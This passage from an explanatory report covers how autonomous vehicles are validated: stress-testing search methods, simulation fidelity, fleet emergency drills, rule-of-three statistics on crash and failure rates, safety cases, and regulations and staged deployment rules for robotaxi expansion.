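Testers can also search for failures directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a framework for finding the most likely path to a failure and demonstrates it on an aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies the framework to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph.

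In one test, a learning program controls a pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in a car's measurements of her position and speed. The program is trained to cause a collision using the least unusual behaviour and sensor errors. At each step, it loses more points the further its choices are from normal pedestrian behaviour and sensor noise. If the run ends without a collision, it loses at least 10,000 more points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. Over many runs, it learns which small deviations lead to a crash.

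Koren and colleagues tested the search method on a deliberately unsafe driving model that reacted only to people already in the road. The search exploited this by having pedestrians move quickly off the kerb. Both of the search programs they compared found collisions, but the one based on a neural network found collisions that were more likely to occur, and did so in fewer simulation steps.

"Most likely" here depends on the pedestrian model, in which pedestrians on average keep walking at a constant speed whether or not a car is coming. Real pedestrians often stop when they notice a car, so a path that is common in the model may be rare on the street.

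Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the search also tends to waste effort on crashes that no car could avoid, such as when a person runs into the side of the car, and to rediscover the same types of failure. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures.

### A failure is not a failure rate

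A search that finds a crash shows that the crash is possible in the simulator, but not how often such crashes will happen. In the study by Jha and colleagues, for instance, 82% of the faults caused a hazard, but those faults were carefully chosen, so the figure does not apply to ordinary driving.

The most likely single path to failure can account for only a small part of the total risk. Suppose a search finds one path with a probability of 10⁻⁸, while another kind of failure has 10,000 variants, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Together the variants have a probability of 10⁻⁶, a hundred times that of the single path. A developer who fixed only that path would remove about 1% of the risk.

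An accurate estimate of failure probability often has to cover several types of failure, but a search for a single failure may settle on one type. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) therefore uses several search programs at once and weights their results.

Early in development, finding failures is more urgent than estimating how likely they are, because every repair helps. The estimate becomes important when a developer has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It requires a credible p(x), the probability distribution over the conditions and faults a vehicle may encounter, and for many faults nobody has the data. A developer may know that a connector can crack without knowing whether it does so once in 10,000 hours or once in a million.

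### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to test a vehicle's safety. Such training is difficult because most of the data contains almost nothing dangerous, so the team removed the uneventful stretches and trained the drivers only on the moments that matter for safety. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, gives another driver running a red light as an example of such a moment.

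The simulated drivers behave normally most of the time and occasionally do something dangerous, such as cutting in closely. Weights like p/q correct for how often they do so. According to the published results, the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast. At that rate, a test that needed 10⁸ ordinary runs would need between 1,000 and 100,000.

The team also used augmented reality to test a real automated car on highway and urban tracks. The car drove on an empty track while its software received simulated traffic as well as real sensor data. This method tests the car with real brakes and tyres in encounters too dangerous to stage with real people, but the simulated cars bypass the physical sensors.

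The main limitation for testing degraded behaviour is that the stress comes from other drivers, not from faults in the car. To estimate the failure rate of a car with a damaged radar, a developer has to add the radar fault to the simulation and assign it a probability. The search then has to cover combinations of the fault and traffic, since either may be harmless without the other.

### Learned world models

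A learned world model is a neural network that learns how light, movement and traffic behave from recorded drives, whereas programmers write those rules in an ordinary simulator. It takes the latest images and the car's next action, then generates the images that might follow. The driving software responds to these, and the cycle repeats. A developer can start from a real recording and have the model generate the same street at night, flooded or with an overturned trailer across it.

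World models could help most with scenes that few cars have recorded, since they can produce reflections and clutter that would take a programmer weeks to build. Yuan and Kurdahi mention DriveArena, a generative platform of this kind, but note that such methods generally do not build tests from hardware faults or check the effects on real on-board computers.

Generated scenes have their own weaknesses. A cyclist may pass behind a van and never reappear, or water on a road may look right but fail to slow the wheels. Camera and lidar data may also disagree in ways they never would in a real scene. Floods and overturned trailers are rare in the training data too, so the model that generates the scenes may be least reliable for the events the developer needs it to simulate. If the driving software learned from the same recordings, both may be unreliable in the same situations.

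World models can generate driving scenes for testing, but they don't show how likely those scenes are on real roads. If a model produces a flooded street in 10% of its outputs, that doesn't mean 10% of real streets flood. World models are therefore more useful at present for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen.

### Can engineers trust the simulation?

The most direct way to check a simulator is to repeat a track test in it. Engineers use the same speed, road surface and fault, and compare when the alarm went off, how hard the car braked and where it stopped. If the car needed 56 metres to stop on the track and 50 in the simulator, the simulated tyres or brakes perform too well. Engineers should keep some track runs aside for this comparison, because a simulator will match the runs they used to adjust it.

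Sensor realism is harder to check. A simulated foggy image can look real to a person but still be easier for the software than real fog. A better test is to compare the software's errors in simulated and real fog of the same density. If a network finds 90% of pedestrians in the simulation but only 70% in real fog, the simulation understates the miss rate by two thirds. Nobody has yet made that comparison for the artificial weather in the earlier perception tests.

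Simulators also produce failures that cannot happen in reality. In *FaultGene*, many of the untrained model's unusable scenarios began with overlapping vehicles or a traffic deadlock. A search program is particularly likely to find such flaws, because it gets the same reward for a collision whether the car or the simulator caused it. Engineers therefore have to examine each type of failure and repeat the important ones on a bench or track.

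These false failures take up time, but somebody can at least examine them. A failure that the simulator cannot produce never appears in the results. If simulated water has no effect on the simulated lidar, even a million trips through floods won't show how a wet road changes the sensor's readings.

### Comparing versions

A common defence of imperfect simulators is that developers mostly use them to compare versions. Suppose the old software crashes in 40 of 1,000 difficult simulated scenarios and the new software in 20. If the simulator shows half as many crashes as would really happen with each version, the real figures are 80 and 40, and the new version is still better. Developers can make the comparison more precise by giving both versions the same traffic, weather and faults. Differential adaptive stress testing searches for cases in which one system fails and the other does not.

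*FaultGene* gives some evidence that rankings are more stable than absolute numbers. With 10% of frames lost, the success rate for overtaking was 62% in the automatically written tests and 55% in those engineered by people. But overtaking was the most sensitive manoeuvre in both sets at every loss rate. The evidence is limited because both sets ran on the same bench and simulator.

The defence fails when the simulator's error favours one version. If simulated rain leaves the lidar data too clean, a new version that relies more heavily on lidar may crash less in the simulator and more on the road. Comparisons are therefore most reliable for changes that have little to do with the simulator's known weaknesses. They may suit a new rule for choosing where to stop, but not a new way of combining sensor data in rain.

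### Testing the whole service

These methods all test one vehicle or a few. The trouble during the San Francisco blackout came from the combination of hundreds of cars, a limited number of assistants and a busy hotline, so an operator has to test that combination too.

| Drill | How an operator could stage it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout | Replay an evening's trips in simulation with the signals dark, and send the resulting requests to real assistants | Waiting times, cars standing in lanes, time until the operator pauses the service |
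| Loss of the mobile network | Disconnect a few empty cars at night, then larger groups | How many leave the traffic lanes, and whether they choose the same places |
| Overloaded staff | Send simulated requests to assistants who are not serving real cars | Waiting times and wrong answers |
| Emergency access | Have firefighters call the hotline about a parked test car | Time until somebody answers, and time until the car moves |

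The main difficulty with drills is scale. In the earlier queue model, 70 assistants can keep up with 630 cars, but with 800 cars, 170 end up waiting. An operator that ran a drill with 600 cars would find no lasting queue and might conclude the service was ready for more.

A smaller drill can reproduce the average wait if the operator reduces the staff in proportion to the number of cars. With 80 cars and 7 assistants, the model again gives a wait of about 2.4 minutes, though chance has a larger effect in a small group. The drill cannot reproduce the blocked streets, however, because 17 stationary cars leave far more room than 170. The operator needs a traffic simulation for that, in which waiting cars hold up other cars, tow trucks and fire engines.

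The published figures on San Francisco's blackout come from a real emergency, not a drill. Waymo's account of its changes since the blackout and Zoox's letter to Senator Markey describe measures against overload but give no drill results. Without those results, a city cannot tell whether the measures would work in another emergency.

A useful report on a drill would give the number of cars and assistants, the longest wait, and how many cars were still in traffic lanes after half an hour. The operator would also need to repeat the drill as the fleet grows.

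## How much evidence is enough before large-scale deployment

After its vehicles pass their tests and drills, a developer still has to decide whether to put thousands more on the road. That decision depends partly on statistics, because a clean record is weak evidence about rare failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a vehicle completes n independent trials without a failure, and the chance of failure in each trial is p. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible failure rate, statisticians look for the p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

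(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, when a system has had no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. After 300 trials, that bound is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. The rule also works for failures per mile or per year.

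In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. American traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or almost 9 billion miles at the human rate.

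Waymo's published crash data now cover more than 220 million miles, up to March 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in that period, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either. Two deaths in 220 million miles is a rate of 0.9 per 100 million, with a 95% upper bound of about 2.9. On deaths alone, the fleet could be much safer than average American driving or more than twice as dangerous. Excluding deaths that Waymo did not cause would lower its rate, but a fair comparison would have to exclude the same kind of deaths from the human rate.

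Driverless fleets are tested by far fewer citywide emergencies than miles of driving. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) puts Waymo's expansion at 15 US cities. If a company operated in 15 cities for a year without a citywide failure, it would have 15 clean city-years, and the upper bound would be 3/15 = 0.2 failures per city per year, or one every five years in each city and three a year across all 15. To lower the bound to one failure in 50 years per city, the company would need 150 clean city-years.

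Waymo's record also includes the San Francisco blackout. Counting that one failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so 15 city-years give an upper bound of 0.32 failures per city per year. Even this bound assumes that the cities are independent trials, which is doubtful because their cars run similar software.

### The argument from crash rates

Crashes are common enough to count, so the usual case for expansion relies on them:

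1. The fleet has had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.
2. The comparison is fair, and the difference is too large to be chance.
3. The miles already driven are a good sample of the conditions to come.
4. Crash rates capture the harm that matters.
5. A service that does less harm than human driving should be free to grow.
6. It is therefore safe to expand the fleet.

The evidence for the first premise is good in Waymo's case. Waymo compares how often its driverless cars crash with estimates of how often people crash on surface streets (roads other than freeways). For miles driven up to March, Quartz reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 93% fewer with injured pedestrians and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. The research includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re and has undergone peer review. In September, Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved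 In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported a slightly higher company figure for serious crashes.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a smaller but still large difference. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) gives roughly 65%. The IIHS figure includes many less serious crashes, which a careful driver cannot always prevent. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

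It is harder to tell whether the comparison is fair. People often don't report minor crashes, so their true rate has to be estimated. Quartz notes that Waymo drives only on city roads it has already mapped. The result also applies to only one company. Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their rollout in Austin.

Crash counts don't show whether driverless cars are becoming more or less likely to crash unless the miles driven are also known. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026, but its fleet was also growing.

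### Do past miles sample the stresses to come?

The third premise is reasonable for ordinary traffic. In 220 million miles, Waymo's cars have met cyclists, delivery vans and late braking in great variety. They have met very few city-wide power cuts, and the 800 or so cars in the San Francisco blackout did not provide 800 independent tests of one. If n cars share an event, and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, they give about as much information as

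n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cars. With n = 800 and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten.

Expansion also changes the conditions a fleet faces. When a fleet grows in a city where it already operates, the same blackout produces more requests for help and more stopped cars. When it moves to a new city, it meets different weather and different emergency services. When it starts using freeways, a planned stop becomes more dangerous. SFist (2026) reports that in spring 2026 Waymo suspended freeway service in the Bay Area and three other places while it reconsidered how its cars handle construction zones. Waymo's long record on city streets could not have shown how well its cars would handle those zones on freeways.

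A good average can also hide poor performance under stress. Suppose a fleet crashes 90% less often than human drivers in ordinary conditions. In severe conditions, which make up 0.1% of its miles, it crashes ten times as often as the human average. Its overall rate is then

0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.11

of the human rate. The published figure would fall only from 90% to 89%.

### The case for expanding anyway

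Supporters of expansion can use the same calculation. If severe conditions hardly affect the average, they account for little of the harm, and most injuries happen on ordinary days. Delaying a safer service would then cause more harm than its rare failures do.

Suppose that, over the miles a driverless fleet would take over next year, human drivers would have 100 serious crashes and the fleet would have 10. Delaying deployment by a year would then result in 90 more serious crashes. Suppose also that a citywide failure delays 200 emergency responses, and that 1% of those delays lead to serious harm. Each failure would then cause two cases of serious harm, so it would take 45 failures a year to offset the 90 crashes avoided.

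This is a strong reply, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that the robotaxis replace human driving. The journalist David Zipper warns in Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) that they may instead replace public transport or lead people to take more car trips. If a fleet has 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, each robotaxi mile must replace more than 0.32 miles of human driving to reduce the number of crashes. Empty trips between passengers make that harder.

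Streetsblog also reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. That is an increase of 0.4%, not the 2.6% Streetsblog gives. Even a 2.6% increase would be weak evidence about Waymo, because other vehicles do most of the driving in the city.

The other assumption is that no failure is much worse than the example. If robotaxis blocked a road during a wildfire evacuation once in 20 years, and 2,000 people were seriously harmed, the yearly average would be 100, more than the 90 crashes the fleet prevents. Fifteen city-years without a failure cannot rule out one that frequent. The numbers are invented to illustrate why the answer can depend on a few very bad events for which there are almost no data.

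A city can also choose an option between full expansion and none. Hiring more hotline staff or improving the places where the cars stop would reduce the harm from emergencies while keeping most of the fleet on the road. A company's claim that its ordinary driving is safe does not justify leaving its fallback weak.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, adds that even if the technology proves safer, cities have many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. This is more relevant to where a city should spend its money and effort than to whether a particular fleet should be allowed to expand.

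### What crash rates leave out

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Understanding AI. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles entered the freeway and got round it. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, another driver trying to get round it hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) to the road below, and two passengers complained of back pain.

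Waymo reported this crash. If the fifth driver had also got past, crash statistics would not include the stop, even though it would have put the traffic behind in the same danger.

A CNN investigation published in June 2026 looked beyond crashes. According to SFist's summary, CNN reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and videos, and documented hundreds of incidents. Waymo cars allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, obstructed emergency crews and drove into floods. San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers often have to help with stalled robotaxis. Waymo replied that such incidents occur in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

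CNN also analysed about 1,200 crashes that Waymo reported between January 2025 and April 2026. According to the summary in HeadTopics' *Waymo*, the cars were not at fault in most of them, and none of the crashes they seemed responsible for caused an injury classed as serious. The investigation therefore supports both the company's claims about crashes and the cities' complaints about obstruction.

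City records show what kinds of trouble occur but rarely how often. Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024) describes a log of 73 complaints since July 2023, including 31 from fire and police officials. Cruise was the subject of 53 complaints and Waymo of 19. Nobody can rank the two companies from these counts, because the log doesn't include how many hours each fleet drove, and people are more likely to complain about a company that is already in the news. Arizona legislators proposed requiring companies to report near misses, but the bill failed, according to SFist.

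Operators could provide the missing figures from their own vehicle data. Four measures would cover most of the problems cities describe. The last column shows what is publicly known about the San Francisco blackout.

| Measure | What to record | Blackout of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Minutes that cars stand in traffic lanes, and the largest number there at once | At least 53 hours of standing in total, with no figure for traffic lanes |
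| Fallback stops | Stops per 10,000 driving hours, by cause and place | 1,593 stops of at least two minutes |
| Time to clear | Time until the car moves or a crew removes it, including the longest case | Waymo declined to say |
| Delay to emergency services | Minutes that each ambulance or fire engine loses, and waiting times on the hotline | 40 minutes for one ambulance, 53 minutes for one caller |

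Each figure should come with the number of driving hours and a separate value for the worst hour of the year. A yearly average would obscure the effect of the blackout because it includes thousands of uneventful hours.

An operator could also improve one measure while worsening another. If its cars keep driving with faults that used to make them stop, they will make fewer fallback stops but may become more dangerous. Regulators should therefore read these measures together, along with the number of crashes and near misses in degraded mode.

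AI Directory reports that a driverless vehicle blocked an ambulance in Austin for about two minutes, and that San Francisco's fire chief says Waymo cars now frequently block fire station exits. A single two-minute delay may do no harm, but frequent delays at a fire station are more worrying because some will coincide with a call on which minutes matter.

### The safety case

Statistics alone cannot show that a car will handle an event that has hardly ever happened. A safety case combines them with other reasons to think the system is safe. It consists of a claim about the system, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

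UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the developer has to address or explain why they don't apply, and it calls for independent assessment. It doesn't require a set number of test miles or particular sensors. It also uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold that shows when a claim in the safety case no longer holds.

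A fragment of an invented case might look like this:

```
CLAIM: A car that loses its mobile connection stays acceptably safe
until it reconnects or a crew removes it.

  1. The car detects the loss within 2 seconds.
     Evidence: 500 simulated losses on a test bench, none slower.

  2. It stops outside the traffic lanes wherever there is room.
     Evidence: 300 road tests with the radio off, no stop in a lane.

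  3. Many cars that lose the connection together do not block streets.
     Evidence: a traffic simulation, and a night drill with 40 cars.

  ASSUMPTION: A crew reaches every stopped car within 30 minutes.
     Evidence: last year's recovery records.

  INDICATOR: If more than 5 cars stand in traffic lanes during any
     network failure, review claim 3 before the fleet grows.
```

The argument is that a lost connection is harmless if the car notices it, stops in a good place and does not add to a general blockage. A reviewer would test each of these conditions. By the rule of three, 500 trials with no slow detections put the chance of one at no more than about 0.6%. But those trials covered only a complete loss of connection, and a very slow connection may never trigger the detector. The 300 road tests put the chance of a stop in a traffic lane at no more than 1%, or about four cars in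 a fleet of 400, if the test streets resemble the rest of the city.

The third claim has weaker support, because a drill with 40 cars cannot reproduce the crowding that 400 would cause. The assumption behind it is weaker still, because recovery records from ordinary days don't show what would happen on a night when hundreds of cars stop at once and the crews are stuck in the same traffic. The layout is useful here because it shows where the claim depends on something nobody has tested.

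A developer can also build a neat safety case around favourable evidence. Independent reviewers can look for omissions only if they see the full case and the company's raw data. A published description of the method does not let outsiders check the result.

Koopman, who led the early drafting of UL 4600, objects to treating a favourable average as proof of safety. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the legal scholar William Widen argue that existing standards focus on hazards engineers have already identified. A driverless vehicle must also enforce its own operating limits, fit into a larger system of people and machines, and respect legal and ethical constraints. A vehicle that blocks a fire engine can fail the last two requirements even if nobody gets hurt.

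In a discussion about Waymo and school buses on Koopman's newsletter, one participant expects society to compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident, and considers a comparison of net statistics invalid. Another suggests that many fewer deaths might be worth some extra danger in rare situations. Both can be partly right. A regulator can accept that a fleet prevents deaths overall and still require the company to fix a known danger to schoolchildren, because a good overall record is no reason to leave that danger unfixed.

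### What the rules require

Approval rules are moving from fixed tests towards safety cases, but they differ in when the authorities look at the evidence.

| Rules | When they bind | Main evidence | Degraded operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | End of January 2027 at the earliest | Audit, safety case, tests, monitoring in service | Performance in failure situations, and a fallback to a mitigated risk condition |
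| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | When a country writes it into its own law | Much the same | Much the same |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | 1 July 2027 | Safety assurance and three kinds of tests | Includes remote assistance |
| US federal rules | Already in force | Self-certification, crash reports, recalls | Mostly action after a defect appears |
| California's rules | Already in force, with emergency duties from July 2026 | State permits | Duties towards emergency services |

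Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted both of its regulations on 24 June 2026. According to that article and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, they were expected to enter into force about a month later. The United Nations notice of 30 July rules this out for Regulation No. 185, because countries have six months to object. Under this regulation, an authority approves each type of vehicle before it is sold. The other, a global technical regulation, is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

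Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout a vehicle's life and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. GlobalAutoRegs lists virtual, track and real-world testing among their duties. After launch, they must report critical and significant occurrences. Connected Automated Driving describes this reporting as a feedback loop for regulators. Whether the reports will help with degraded operation depends on what counts as an occurrence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance includes reporting templates with thresholds, but an obstruction without a crash may fall below them.

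The data recorder is better suited to crashes than to obstructions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a May amendment to the global regulation set the image recording interval at 7 seconds before and after an event. Those 14 seconds may show how a car came to a stop, but not why it was still there half an hour later.

China published its standard on 30 July 2026, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024 and covers passenger and goods vehicles, but not automatic parking. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must improve safety assurance throughout the product's life and run simulation, field and road tests. IGARR's *China* (2026), which dates from March, before the final text, lists both conformity tests and an assessment of the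 safety case. China's representative told the UN working group that the national rules build on the global draft but add more detailed provisions. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance.

In the United States, no federal agency approves an ADS before deployment. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet existing safety standards, and NHTSA can grant exemptions or act on defects. Engadget reports, for example, that Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency. A software recall can fix a whole fleet quickly, but usually only after someone has encountered the defect.

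Federal practice may change. The US representative told the UN working group that her country intended to publish the draft global regulation for public comment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA also submitted a paper for a UN meeting on 6 to 9 October. The paper lists possible guidance chapters on emergency responders, remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and driverless deployment, but the list creates no obligations yet.

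The states fill part of the gap, but unevenly. Austin officials said in 2023 that Texas law left them no power to regulate automated vehicles, according to Fortune (2023). California requires permits and also has rules for emergencies. From 1 July 2026, a state law called AB 1777 requires companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds, according to Machine Herald (2026). Under the same law, a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area that emergency officials close by electronic message. California has also adopted rules that let police cite the operators of automated vehicles, according to SFist.

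These limits only partly deal with two problems from the San Francisco blackout. An assistant who answers within 30 seconds may still need ten minutes to move the car, and a message to leave an area cannot reach cars that have lost their connection.

### Expanding in stages

If a regulator demands proof before a new fleet is deployed, the company can never collect enough city-years, because it has to operate in cities to get them. If the regulator instead lets the fleet grow freely, a weakness shared by all its cars may not be seriously tested until thousands of them are on the road.

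A third option is to expand in stages, with publicly known conditions for growing and stopping set in advance. Each stage limits the number of cars in a city, so a failure does less damage. Companies already do something similar on their own terms. Waymo, for example, told Fortune in 2023 that it reviews its readiness before every step. The two approaches differ in who sets the conditions and whether the company can change them after a bad month.

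A deployment stage could end with drills for emergencies that are rare in real traffic. By the rule of three, 30 drills without a failure put an upper bound of about 10% on the chance of failure in that kind of emergency. If each of 15 cities had one such emergency a year, the fleet would need two years to encounter 30. The drills have to be realistic and varied, though, because repeating an easy one 30 times proves very little.

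A city can base a stopping rule on the measures of obstruction. Suppose it accepts an average of two serious obstructions of emergency vehicles per quarter and freezes expansion after six or more in one quarter. At the acceptable rate, chance alone would trigger a freeze in about 1.7% of quarters. If the true rate is three times as high, the rule would trigger a freeze in 55% of quarters, and in at least one of two consecutive quarters 80% of the time. A lower limit would detect the problem sooner but would also freeze more fleets whose true rate was acceptable.

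This assumes that the obstructions happen independently. A blackout can cause a dozen obstructions in an evening, so the city needs a second rule for clusters, such as a freeze and an investigation after any event in which more than 20 cars block traffic lanes at once. It should also decide in advance how often it will check the fleet. If it checks a safe fleet every month with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, it will get at least one false alarm in 46% of years.

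Staged expansion still exposes the public to risk at each stage, and every pause delays the benefits in ordinary driving. A stage without incidents may also create false confidence if the emergency that would have exposed a weakness did not occur. Results from one software version may not apply to the next, but a regulator could require the company to repeat only the drills affected by the update, without restarting the whole stage.

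The response to a failure should match its cause. If an assistance centre could not cope with 800 cars, the company can return to the last fleet size the centre handled well while it hires staff or makes the cars need help less often. If the cars misjudge floodwater, shrinking the fleet leaves each car just as likely to drive into it, so the company has to restrict where and when they drive. Before the fleet grows again, the company should show that it has fixed the failure by passing a drill or test that the fleet would previously have failed.
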